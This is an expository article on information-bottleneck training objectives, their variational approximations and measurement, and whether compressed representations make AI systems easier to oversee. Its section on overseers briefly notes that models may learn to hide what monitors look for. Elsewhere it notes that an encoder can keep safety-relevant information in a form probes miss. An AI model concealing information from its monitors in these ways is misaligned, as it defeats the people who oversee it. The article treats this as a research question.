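# Information-theoretic training objectives and whether compressed representations are easier to oversee

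## What compression means here and why it might help oversight

An information-theoretic training objective scores a neural network during training on how much information its internal values carry, as well as on whether its answers are right. The best known is the information bottleneck, which rewards the network for predicting a target and penalizes it for every bit it keeps about its input. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed it in 1999 as a general account of relevance in signals such as speech and protein sequences. People who work on AI safety are interested in it because they hope that a network that keeps less information may be easier for a person or another program to check.

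### Bits, representations and what a network can lose

As a toy example, suppose the input X consists of three independent fair coin flips, a, s and n, each 0 or 1. The bit a is the answer the task requires, and n is noise. The bit s is a fact that matters for safety, such as whether the person making a request means harm. Because the flips are independent, a gives no information about s or n.

A representation, written Z, is the set of internal values that a network computes from X and uses to produce its output. If a network copies a and drops the rest, then Z = a. The computation may involve chance, so the same input may give slightly different values of Z each time.

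The entropy of a quantity V, written H(V), is the average uncertainty about its value. In bits, H(V) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), where p(v) is the probability that V has the value v. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and the three-bit input has 3 bits.

Mutual information, I(A;B), is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It equals H(B) − H(B|A), where H(B|A) is the uncertainty about B that remains once A is known. A network that copies a perfectly has I(Z;a) = 1 bit. If its copy comes out wrong one time in ten, the figure falls to about 0.53. (Some papers count in nats; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.)

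The data processing inequality is the rule that processing cannot create information. If Z depends on the target Y only through X, then I(Z;Y) is at most I(X;Y). The same rule applies from layer to layer, so if a layer passes on only a, no later layer can recover s. Achille and Soatto (2017) point out in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* that residual networks have skip connections that carry values around a layer, so the rule applies between whole blocks but need not apply between single layers.

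A representation Z is sufficient for a target Y if it keeps all the information the input X has about Y, that is, if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). For the target a, Z = a is sufficient. So is Z = (a, s, n), which is a full copy of the input. Because a full copy is sufficient for any target, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, call it a trivial choice and add a second condition. A sufficient representation is minimal if no other sufficient one has a smaller I(X;Z). For the same input, the minimal sufficient Z holds 1 of the 3 bits when the target is a and 2 when the target is (a, s).

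### The information bottleneck objective

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) addresses a gap in rate distortion theory, the older theory of lossy compression. That theory gives the shortest code for a signal at a tolerable level of distortion, but someone must first choose how to measure distortion, and that choice determines which features of the signal count. The paper's main example is speech. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, so a code that has to preserve only the words can be very short, but the same transcript is nearly useless for identifying the speaker. The paper therefore introduces a second variable, Y, and defines relevant information as information about Y.

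With β as the weight on compression, the objective is to choose the way of computing Z from X that minimises

H(Y|Z) + β · I(X;Z)

H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about the target Y that remains for someone who sees only Z, and it is zero when Z determines Y. I(X;Z) is the number of bits that Z keeps about the input X, useful or not. Each bit kept adds β to the loss, so keeping it lowers the loss only if it removes more than β bits of uncertainty about Y. A larger β therefore means more compression.

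Achille and Soatto write the objective in this form, and so does *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), with the usual prediction loss in place of H(Y|Z). The 1999 paper uses I(X;Z) − β · I(Z;Y), with β on the other term. The two versions are equivalent because H(Y|Z) = H(Y) − I(Z;Y) and H(Y) is fixed by the data. The β used here is one divided by the 1999 β, which is easy to misread because a large β in the older convention means hardly any compression.

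For the three-bit input and β = 0.1, the costs are small enough to work out in full:

| Representation Z | I(X;Z), in bits | Cost with target a | Cost with target (a, s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, s, n) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (a, s) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| a | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| a constant | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The loss is lowest with Z = a for the first target and Z = (a, s) for the second, which are the minimal sufficient representations. If β is 2 and the target is a, storing a gives a loss of 2 and storing nothing gives a loss of 1, so the best network stores nothing and guesses. *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (2026) gives the general reason. By the data processing inequality, Z never carries more information about Y than about X, so each stored bit can remove at most one bit of uncertainty about Y, and the empty code has the lowest loss whenever β is above 1. When β is 0, storage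 adds nothing to the loss, so a full copy of the input ties with the minimal code.

Tishby and colleagues showed that the objective groups inputs by what they imply about Y. The closer two inputs' implied distributions over Y are, the more readily the inputs share a code. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which follows from the derivation rather than being assumed. Their algorithm repeats three steps: assign each input to codes, favouring codes that are common and that predict the right Y; recompute how common each code is; and recompute what each code predicts. The toy case has eight possible inputs. With target a, the four inputs that have a = 0 all imply the same answer and form one group, and the other four form a second. With target (a, s), there are four groups of two.

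All this assumes that the joint distribution of X and Y is known, which it never is for images or text. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy write that solving the problem exactly for complicated distributions seems impossible, even numerically, so people train networks with losses that approximate the objective.

### What an overseer does with a representation

An overseer is a person, audit team or monitoring program that checks what a model is doing. Overseers can use representations in four ways. They can read the internal values, or a translation of them into named features, to describe what the network has picked up. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read one chosen property from Z, such as malicious intent. They can intervene by changing Z and seeing what happens to the output. Or they can record what Z looks like in normal use and raise an alarm when it looks different.

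The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives worked examples of several of these. In one, a medical chatbot tells a user who fainted to go to hospital, then drops the advice when the user pushes back. The intervention is to collect pairs of texts that show firm and sycophantic behaviour, average the difference in activations between them, and add that average to the model's activations while it writes. In another, a monitoring program tracks internal features in real time and halts the output when features about explosives start to drive features about a chemical ingredient.

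Monitoring a model's internals may reveal deceptive reasoning that doesn't show in its output. Barez and colleagues list practical difficulties with this: there are millions of features to choose from, legitimate reasoning can look suspicious, and models may learn to hide whatever the monitor looks for. Also, interventions that use a direction extracted from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks.

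Compression would help with some of these difficulties more than others. A smaller representation gives a reader less to examine, and less irrelevant variation in Z should allow a more precise description of normal use, which should mean fewer false alarms. Compression could hurt a probe for s, which works only if s is still in Z. A penalty on the number of bits has no obvious effect against a model that learns to hide things.

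### Less to inspect, better organised, or only what matters

Arguments that compression helps oversight rest on one of three claims: that it leaves less to inspect, better organised structure, or only what matters. Writers often shift from one claim to another, but one can be true without the others, so a result that supports one may have no bearing on the rest.

The simplest argument is that there is less to inspect. *AnyBottle* (2026) makes this argument for concept bottleneck models, which route their decisions through a layer of human-readable concepts. It holds that fewer and more coherent concepts can support debugging, regulatory compliance and human oversight. Rimsky (2023) makes a broader version of the argument in *A framing for interpretability*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. The post describes the purpose of interpretability as getting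 stronger guarantees about a complicated function. Testing a model from outside cannot give enough assurance if the input that triggers bad behaviour is hard to find. A compressed and modular description of the network would let people check its important properties more efficiently.

I(X;Z) counts bits, but an overseer who opens a layer sees numbers. Achille and Soatto note that a minimal representation need not have few dimensions. In the toy case, a network could spread the single bit a over four thousand neurons and still count as perfectly compressed. A list of fifty named concepts is shorter to read than a list of five hundred, but a low I(X;Z) does not guarantee that the overseer has less to read.

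On better organised structure, Rimsky's post treats compression and modularity as separate requirements. It compares networks to software, where a Python file is easier to understand than a compiled program because it is divided into functions and reusable parts with sensible names. Being text is not enough, since minified JavaScript (code with the spacing and meaningful names stripped out to save space) is also text and is hard to follow. Rimsky gave several reasons to expect networks to have modular structure: the world is itself modular, people already have good abstractions for much of the training data, and step-by-step learning methods find modular solutions more easily. One reader replied that trained networks are already the compressed version because of superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This is a serious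 reply, because such packing saves space but makes each neuron harder to interpret.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, have turned the intuition into a formal argument. They divide an explanation's length into two parts: the length needed to describe the network's parts and wiring, and the length needed to relate those parts to human concepts. Rewriting a network in a more compact form shortens the explanation only if the first length falls by at least as much as any increase in the second. They warn that a concise description is not necessarily easy to understand. Their argument that the two lengths usually fall together relies on the weak principle of explanatory optimism, a conjecture that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has learned real explanatory knowledge. Their guarantee therefore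 holds only if the code used to measure length ranks descriptions in the same order as people would rank them for ease of understanding. Whether any particular code does so is an empirical question.

Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, reached a similar position from experiments with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. They looked for the dictionary that gave the shortest accurate description of handwritten digits. The best one had features for significant line segments, and it did better than dictionaries of whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. This is encouraging because a person would choose roughly the same features. But Ayonrinde and Pearce also argue that brevity is not enough for interpretability, so they require each feature to make sense separately.

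These three arguments concern an analyst who shortens the description of a network or its activations, whereas the information bottleneck changes what the network stores. Achille and Soatto connect good organisation to training. They call a representation disentangled when its components are statistically independent, and they measure departures from independence with total correlation, which is zero for a disentangled representation. They argue that limiting the information in a network's weights, combined with stacking noisy layers, pushes training towards such representations. They are clear that the bottleneck objective alone does not impose disentanglement, because any reversible re-encoding of Z is exactly as sufficient and minimal as Z.

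Even when a representation's components are independent, an overseer may not be able to read the needed information easily. Suppose two networks represent the target (a, s). One stores a and s. The other stores a and a bit t, which is 1 when a and s differ and 0 when they agree. Both representations hold 2 bits, are minimal and sufficient, and have zero total correlation because their two bits are independent. The objective therefore scores them equally. The second representation still determines s, but neither of its bits alone gives any information about s. A linear probe for s, which can only apply a threshold to a weighted sum, gets at most three of the four combinations right. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) makes the same distinction between what a representation contains and what a restricted reader can extract.

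The mathematics is on firmer ground with the claim that compression leaves only what matters. Achille and Soatto define a nuisance as anything that affects the input and is independent of the target. For a sufficient Z they prove that the information it holds about any nuisance N has a ceiling:

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y)

With target a, a full copy of the input can hold at most 3 − 1 = 2 bits of nuisance information, and it does hold 2. For Z = a, the maximum is zero. So as long as the representation stays sufficient, reducing I(X;Z) removes only irrelevant information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies this idea to layers of named concepts. It limits how much information the concepts carry about the raw input, on the grounds that a concept is truly interpretable only if irrelevant input detail has not leaked into it.

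But "what matters" in this theorem means only the target. In the toy case with target a, the safety bit s is by definition a nuisance, as n is. Rimsky wrote that researchers have a good idea of which signals they care about, and a reader of the post called this dubious. This dispute has practical consequences for a bottleneck, because someone has to specify the signals as Y before training starts. Keeping the whole input roughly reconstructible doesn't avoid that choice. *Decision Sufficiency* points out that a high-fidelity reconstruction can still lose what a system needs to decide whether to refuse a request, ask for clarification or give limited help.

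The definition of a nuisance also excludes shortcuts that correlate with the label in the training data, such as a hospital's watermark on its scans. These are not independent of the target, so the ceiling does not apply to them. *AnyBottle* gives a similar warning about its own method, which trains a concept layer to match an existing black-box model. If that model relies on a shortcut, a faithful concept layer may reproduce the shortcut without exposing it, so a compact set of concepts does not prove that the model is sound.

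A real network's representations may also fall short of the ideal. *What do your logits know?* (2026) observes that they may discard information relevant to the prediction and may retain irrelevant information. Researchers dispute whether ordinary training compresses at all, and the residual connections that language models rely on tend to work against compression.

### Shrinking the model is a different operation

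Engineers also use "compression" to mean making a trained model smaller or reducing the compute needed to run it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the usual methods. Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the output. Quantisation stores numbers at lower precision, for example in 8 or 4 bits. Distillation trains a smaller network to match the outputs of a larger one.

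These methods reduce the size of the network, whereas the information bottleneck limits what the network retains about each input. Neither implies the other, since a heavily pruned network may still carry all of a, s and n from its first layer to its last, and a very large network may reduce every input to a. The 4 bits used to store a quantised weight are not a measure of I(X;Z).

A shrunken model is also not necessarily easier to oversee. Engineers normally judge compression by task accuracy or by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) tracked the sparse-autoencoder features that people use to interpret a model as precision fell from 8 bits to 4, and reports that perplexity can miss damage to them. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Chhabra and Khalili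 in which pruning and quantisation altered the mechanisms behind a language model's refusals while its standard capability scores held steady. Anyone who has validated a probe or monitor on the full-size model would therefore have to validate it again on the smaller one.

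## Choosing and writing a compression objective

Writing a compression objective means deciding what the representation must predict, which part of the network to compress, how to count the bits it keeps, and how heavily to penalize each bit. The objective also needs a computable substitute for I(X;Z). *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) introduced a common one, the variational information bottleneck (VIB).

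### The target and the place to squeeze

In supervised training, the target is the label. Self-supervised training has no labels. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) describes a family of self-supervised methods that take two views of the same input, such as two crops of a photograph, and train the network so that the two representations predict each other. These methods treat information that the views don't share as irrelevant. In an autoencoder, the target is the input itself, and the loss balances the number of bits kept against the quality of the reconstruction.

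The choice of objective determines whether the safety bit s in the three-bit example is kept. If the target is the label a, s is discarded as irrelevant, while an objective based on two views keeps s only if it appears in both. Alemi and colleagues contrast their method, the VIB, with an earlier fair autoencoder, whose designer has to specify which sensitive parts of the input to ignore. The VIB learns which parts are irrelevant, which saves the designer work but also means that nobody lists in advance what will be discarded.

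Z can be any set of values between input and output. *VIB-AVSR* (2026), a speech recogniser that feeds sound and video into a language model, compresses the audio activations at one layer. Earlier robotics work put the bottleneck on the encoder that reads the scene, while *Information Filtering via Variational Regularization for Robot Manipulation* (2026) moves it to the decoder side. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) takes Z to be the logits, the scores a language model gives to each possible next token.

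The placement of the bottleneck determines which layers an overseer can expect to be simpler. By the data processing inequality, layers after the bottleneck contain no more information about the input than the bottleneck does, provided no information bypasses it. In *VIB-AVSR*, for example, the decoder also receives video and text, and a penalty on the audio code does not limit the information in those inputs. Layers before the bottleneck may still contain all the information in the input, so a bottleneck on the logits does not simplify the model's interior.

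### Deriving the variational loss

The objective to approximate is H(Y|Z) + β · I(X;Z). The derivation replaces each term with a computable upper bound, so training minimizes an upper bound on the objective rather than the objective itself.

For each input x, a noisy encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every dimension of the code, then draws z at random from the Gaussian they define, written p(z|x). The noise is essential because a continuous code needs noise or rounding to keep I(X;Z) finite, as *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) points out.

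For the prediction term, a second network, the decoder, supplies a guess q(y|z) at the true probability p(y|z). Guessing wrongly can only add to the loss:

E[−log q(y|z)] = H(Y|Z) + E[KL(p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z))] ≥ H(Y|Z)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, and E is an average over the data and the noise. The left side is cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, so this half of the objective needs no new loss term.

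The compression term is I(X;Z) = E[log p(z|x) − log p(z)]. The encoder gives p(z|x) directly, but p(z), the distribution of codes over all possible inputs, is out of reach. Alemi and colleagues put a fixed distribution r(z) in its place, called the prior, and in their experiments it is a standard normal. Again the substitution can only add:

E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))] = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)) ≥ I(X;Z)

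The left side is the rate. Adding the two replacements and averaging over N training examples gives the loss:

L = (1/N) Σ [ −log q(yₙ|zₙ) + β · KL(p(z|xₙ) ‖ r(z)) ]

*What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (Tavakoli and Bose, 2026) states that this loss equals the true objective only when the decoder's predictions match p(y|z) and the prior matches p(z).

Gradient descent needs the derivative of z with respect to μ and σ, and a random draw has no such derivative. The reparameterisation trick rewrites the draw as z = μ(x) + σ(x) · ε, where ε is standard normal noise that does not depend on the network. For a given ε, raising μ by 0.01 raises z by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 changes z by 0.01 · ε, so training can proceed as usual.

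For a Gaussian code and a standard normal prior the rate has a simple formula. In nats, each dimension costs

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 give a penalty of ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), which is about 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. Of the 0.82 nats, 0.5 come from moving the mean away from zero and 0.32 from making the noise narrower than the prior. A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has zero penalty and the same distribution for every input. The penalties are summed over dimensions, of which Alemi and colleagues used 256. An implementation that averages them instead in effect divides β by 256.

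The formula is the main practical attraction. According to *IBNorm* (2025), explicit bottleneck objectives rely on auxiliary networks to estimate mutual information, which makes them compute-intensive and often unstable in large models. This criticism applies more to methods that train a separate estimator than to the VIB, which the robot paper uses because it doesn't need one. Other recent uses include *VIB-Probe* (2026), which detects hallucinations in vision-language models, and *CAP* (2026), which turns the loss into a reinforcement-learning reward for training prompts that make a language model withhold unwanted knowledge.

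### Other ways to count the cost

The main alternatives keep some measure of prediction or class structure but change what the loss penalizes. In the table, β always multiplies the penalty term.

| Objective | What training minimises | What it charges for |
|---|---|---|
| Variational bottleneck | prediction loss + β · rate | everything Z keeps about the input, plus any mismatch with the prior |
| Conditional entropy bottleneck | prediction loss + β · [I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z)] | what Z keeps beyond the target |
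| Deterministic bottleneck | prediction loss + β · H(Z) | the variety of codes in use |
| Decodable bottleneck | a chosen reader's prediction loss + β · what that reader can tell apart within a class | detail that the reader can use |
| Discrete codebook | reconstruction error, with at most T · log₂ K bits available | nothing, below a fixed ceiling |
| Rate reduction | spread within classes − spread overall | disorder within each class |
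| Description length of weights | prediction loss + β · KL(weights, prior) | what the weights keep about the training data |

*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) introduces an objective whose penalty, in the three-bit example with target a, is 2 bits for a full copy of the input and zero for Z = a. The penalty is therefore zero at the minimal sufficient code, and any positive value estimates the irrelevant information that remains. The VIB rate can be read this way only if I(X;Y) is already known. With ideal optimisation the two objectives give the same tradeoff, since a weight of β in the ordinary bottleneck corresponds to β/(1 − β) in Fischer's. In practice they differ because Fischer learns a separate prior for each class, so the codes for different classes can be far apart without increasing the penalty.

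Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, penalize the entropy of the code, H(Z), instead of its mutual information with the input, I(X;Z). An encoder can lower I(X;Z) by adding noise, but noise does not lower H(Z), so the best encoder always assigns a given input to the same code. Their algorithm tends to assign inputs to codes that already have many, and a code that loses all its inputs is never used again. H(Z) is a closer measure than I(X;Z) of how much someone would have to read to go through the codes one by one. The objective works only for discrete codes, because the entropy of a continuous code can fall without limit.

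These objectives do not depend on how a network lays out its information, so they give the earlier code that stored a and t (whether a and s differ) the same score as one that stores a and s. In *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) address this by fixing a family of readers, V, in advance and counting only usable information, which is the reduction in prediction loss that the best reader in V can achieve. If V consists of one linear probe for a and one for s, the layout (a, s) has 2 usable bits, while (a, t) has only 1 because a linear probe for s cannot reduce its average loss on that layout.

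Dubois and colleagues measure waste by giving random labels to training examples of the same class and training extra readers to predict those labels, while training the encoder to make the readers fail. This objective is the closest to an overseer's interests, but the encoder can lower the penalty by putting s in a form that readers in V miss, without removing it. Training the encoder and the extra readers against each other is also harder than adding a formula to the loss.

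A discrete codebook limits how many bits the representation can carry, instead of penalizing the rate in the loss. The quantizer replaces each encoder output with the nearest of K learned vectors and passes only that vector to the decoder. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gives the budget as T · log₂ K bits for T tokens, so 256 tokens from a codebook of 1,024 entries can carry at most 2,560 bits. This limit holds for every input, whereas a VIB rate is an average. A person can also at least list the codebook's entries. Codebooks are standard in systems that turn images into tokens for generative models.

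Snapping to the nearest codebook entry has no useful gradient. *Beyond Stationarity* (2026) describes the usual workaround, the straight-through estimator, which passes the gradient back as if the snapping had not happened. Codebooks can also collapse, where the network uses only a few of the entries. *Transporting Quantiles to Codebook* (2026) still treats collapse as unresolved and proposes a new way to spread the data evenly over the entries. Fang and colleagues prove that the codebook with the least error normally uses every entry, but that a codebook can use every entry and still be poor.

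Rate reduction, which *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (2020) introduced, asks for compact classes inside a representation that is as spread out as possible. As *Semantic-based Distributed Learning for Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (2026) writes it, the coding rate of m representations with d dimensions, stored to within an error ε, is

R = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(mε²)) ZZᵀ)

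Here I is the identity matrix and Z holds the representations as columns. Training maximises R for the whole set minus the average R within classes. Suppose two equal classes consist of vectors of length 1 in two dimensions, and ε = 0.5. If each class lies along its own axis, the score is 2.32 − 1.58 = 0.74 bits. If both lie along the same axis, the score is 0, even when one class sits at +1 and the other at −1 and a simple threshold separates them. The objective therefore rewards a particular geometry, which supports the claim that compression organises representations better more than the claim that it leaves less to inspect.

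Maximal coding rate reduction is an active area of research. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) is a textbook based largely on the principle. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) lists uses in clustering, incremental learning and self-supervised learning, along with CRATE, a transformer whose parts have explicit roles in compressing representations and making them sparse.

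Description length counts bits of storage. In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) explain that the rate is the number of extra bits needed to store a code z with a scheme designed for the prior. The same calculation works for weights, with a distribution over weights in place of p(z|x). Achille and Soatto's limit on the information in weights takes this form. Ayonrinde and Pearce instead counted bits for activations when they searched for the shortest accurate dictionary. As with pruning, storing the weights in few bits does not by itself make I(X;Z) small.

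### Sweeping β and reading the curve

No formula gives the right β. The usual practice is to train at several values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, with several random seeds for each, and to record the test accuracy and the measured rate. Tavakoli and Bose did this at eight values with ten seeds. Part of their sweep follows, for the MNIST handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs, with rates converted to bits:

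| β | MNIST accuracy | MNIST rate | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 95.9% | 21.1 | 58.0% | 30.0 |
| 0.036 | 94.5% | 8.9 | 54.2% | 9.3 |
| 0.134 | 91.1% | 5.5 | 41.9% | 3.5 |
| 0.259 | 86.3% | 4.2 | 26.7% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 67.7% | 2.7 | 10.3% | 0.0 |

Accuracy is best plotted against rate rather than β, because the same β can give different rates on different datasets: β = 0.259 leaves 4.2 bits on one dataset and 1.6 on the other. On MNIST, reducing the rate from 21.1 to 8.9 bits lowers accuracy by 1.4 points, and reducing it further to 2.7 bits lowers accuracy by another 27. Identifying one of ten equally likely digits takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so any lower rate must reduce accuracy. The interesting settings lie just before accuracy starts to drop steeply.

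The setting with the best accuracy is usually not the most compressed one that works. Alemi and colleagues got their lowest MNIST error, 1.13% compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network, with β between 0.001 and 0.01. The rate there was 10 to 100 bits, enough to encode much more than the digit's identity. It would therefore be wrong to tune β for accuracy and then describe the representation as minimal.

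In classification, when each input has exactly one correct label, the ideal solution is the same for every β between 0 and 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues showed this, and *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) restates it as a theorem. In the three-bit example with target a, storing just a is best at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.9. When Kolchinsky and colleagues swept β on MNIST, they found only three solutions: no compression, storing exactly the label, and storing nothing. The gradual decline in the table above therefore probably comes more from Gaussian codes and imperfect training than from a real tradeoff between bits and accuracy.

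Their remedy is to penalise I(X;Z)², so that each further bit adds a larger penalty than the last. Different values of β then gave codes with ten, six, three and one clusters, but the clusters made little sense. One run with three clusters put the digit 1 in one, 7 in another and the remaining eight digits in the third, and other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. The objective determined how much information the code kept but not which distinctions it kept, and only determining the distinctions would help a reader. Alemi, Poole and colleagues instead choose a target rate and penalise any departure from it.

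Sweeping β takes a lot of compute because each value normally requires training a new network. Tavakoli and Bose train one network without any penalty, freeze it, and fit only a small compressor and decoder for each β. This cut the estimated arithmetic 7.7-fold and the training time by about half. Average accuracy over the eight settings and four datasets rose from 57.3% to 65.6%, mostly because the small compressors kept working under heavy penalties. Under light penalties, their cross-entropy and calibration were worse.

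The shortcut has a serious drawback for oversight because the frozen network is as uncompressed as any other, and the compressor receives only the network's ten class probabilities. A good curve from this method therefore provides almost no information about the layers an overseer would want to read.

### How the objective fails

The most visible failure is collapse to the prior. The encoder outputs mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input, so the rate falls to zero and the decoder can only guess. In Tavakoli and Bose's runs on all four datasets pooled, β = 0.5 gave a rate of 0.0002 nats, 12.6% accuracy, and a cross-entropy of 2.30 nats, which is what uniform guessing among ten classes gives. At β slightly below 0.5, whether a run collapsed depended partly on the random seed.

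In theory, collapse occurs at β = 1. On MNIST, Alemi and colleagues saw errors rise sharply once β exceeded about 0.01, Kolchinsky and colleagues saw total collapse at about 0.45, and Tavakoli and Bose's separate MNIST networks were still 68% accurate at 0.5. The three experiments used different networks and different estimates of the rate, so the effect of a given β in one paper is a poor guide to its effect in another. Besides lowering β, a common remedy for collapse is to start training with no penalty and raise it gradually.

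A loose bound is harder to notice. *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025) states that the rate equals I(X;Z) plus the mismatch between the actual codes and the prior. Suppose a network stores the bit a as a mean of +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rate is 1.18 bits, but Z carries only about 0.91 bits because the two distributions overlap a little. If the mean is +1 for every input, the rate is still 1.18 bits and Z carries nothing. A falling rate may therefore mean only that the codes fit the prior better. Learning the prior, or fitting it to the codes as Tavakoli and Bose do, narrows the gap between the rate and I(X;Z).

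Because the rate can only err by being too high, a low rate is good evidence of compression and a high rate is weak evidence against it. But the rate applies to one noisy draw of z, so a system that passes on the exact mean μ(x), or averages a dozen draws as Alemi and colleagues did in some tests, may reveal more than the rate suggests. The rate is also an average over inputs. If one request in a thousand uses 20 bits and the rest use none, the rate is 0.02 bits, and the rare request may be the one an overseer cares about.

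A model can also perform well while its decoder ignores the bottleneck. Alemi, Poole and colleagues showed this using artificial data, in which each observation carried 0.5 nats about a hidden binary variable, and a decoder strong enough to generate the data without the code. Trained with the standard autoencoder loss (β = 1), the model produced a code with 0.0002 nats. When the same model was trained towards a rate of 0.5, its code reached 0.4999 nats and recovered the hidden variable. Both versions reproduced the data almost perfectly, so it was impossible to tell from their outputs that one of the codes was almost empty.

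A classifier that sees only Z cannot ignore Z and stay accurate, but a language model can if it has a second input or skip connections around the bottleneck. A simple check is to swap the codes between inputs and see whether the predictions change. If they barely change, the model's behaviour barely depends on the code, even if the code is small and easy to read.

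## Measuring whether a network has compressed its input

Showing that a network has compressed its input requires measuring I(X;Z), but in most trained networks the true value is either infinite or always at its maximum. Researchers get the figures they report by rounding the activations or adding noise to them, so the figures depend on the rounding or noise as well as on the network. Researchers have argued about compression since 2017, when an influential paper claimed that ordinary training compresses representations without any compression penalty. If that were generally true, the objectives in the previous section would be much less necessary.

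### Why the true value is uninformative

An ordinary network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. Suppose there are 4,096 equally likely inputs, one for each pattern of 12 bits, and a layer uses tanh, an activation function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Different inputs almost always produce different activations, even if the difference is tiny. The activations therefore identify the input, and I(X;Z) is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits at every such layer, before, during and after training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) notes that this is true even when deeper layers have fewer neurons, because arbitrarily fine variations in an activation can encode the input. If the inputs are continuous, I(X;Z) is infinite for the same reason.

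The VIB avoids this problem because its encoder adds noise, and its rate is an upper bound on I(X;Z). For a layer without noise, the usual solution is binning. The researcher divides each neuron's range into m equal bins, records only which bin each activation falls into, and computes the entropy of the result. For a layer with d neurons,

I(X; binned Z) ≤ d · log₂ m

With two neurons and 30 bins per neuron, the estimate can be at most 9.8 bits, so it stays below 12 bits whatever the network has learned. Using 256 bins raises the limit to 16 bits, so the estimate can reach 12.

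Binning can also make information appear to fall during training. Suppose a tanh neuron multiplies its input by a weight w, and the input is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. Divide the range from -1 to 1 into 30 equal bins. When w = 0.5, the activations are 0.46, 0.76 and 0.91, which fall into three different bins, so the estimated information about the input is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. When w = 2, the activations are 0.964, 0.9993 and 0.99999. All three fall into the top bin, which starts at 0.933, so the estimate is zero. The activations still differ, and a later layer with large enough weights could separate them again.

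Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the binned measurement on the network from the 2017 paper with smaller and smaller bins. The curves converged to 8.3 nats, equal to the input's full 12 bits.

### The claim that training compresses by itself

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small tanh networks, with layers narrowing from 12 neurons to 2, to assign one of two labels to each of 4,096 input patterns. They measured information by sorting each neuron's output into 30 bins, averaged the results over 50 runs, and plotted each layer on the information plane, a graph with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y) on the vertical axis.

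Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported two phases of training. The layers first gained information about both the input and the label in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase. The researchers argued that this compression explains why deep networks generalise, or perform well on inputs they were not trained on. When they trained on only 5% of the data, compression also removed information about the label, which they interpreted as overfitting.

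They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which computes each update from a small random batch of examples. Early in training, the updates mostly agree on a direction. Later they become small and noisy, and they argued that this noise makes the weights change randomly in ways that erase irrelevant detail. Alomrani (2021) objects in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* that no derivation supports this step, and that the account doesn't explain how the noise could erase detail without harming generalisation.

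### Objections and the dispute over estimators

Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, reran the experiment with ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The ReLU network performed about as well as the tanh network but showed no compression phase. They attributed this to tanh activations piling up near −1 and 1 as the weights grow, as in the three-input example above, whereas ReLU has no upper limit. The tanh network still showed compression when they trained it on the full dataset at each step instead of random batches, so noise in the updates could not be the cause.

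They also studied deep linear networks, which have no activation function. If the inputs and the added noise are Gaussian, the information in such a network can be calculated exactly, without binning. These networks also learned to generalise without a compression phase. This is strong evidence against the claim that generalisation requires compression, although linear networks are much simpler than the ones people use.

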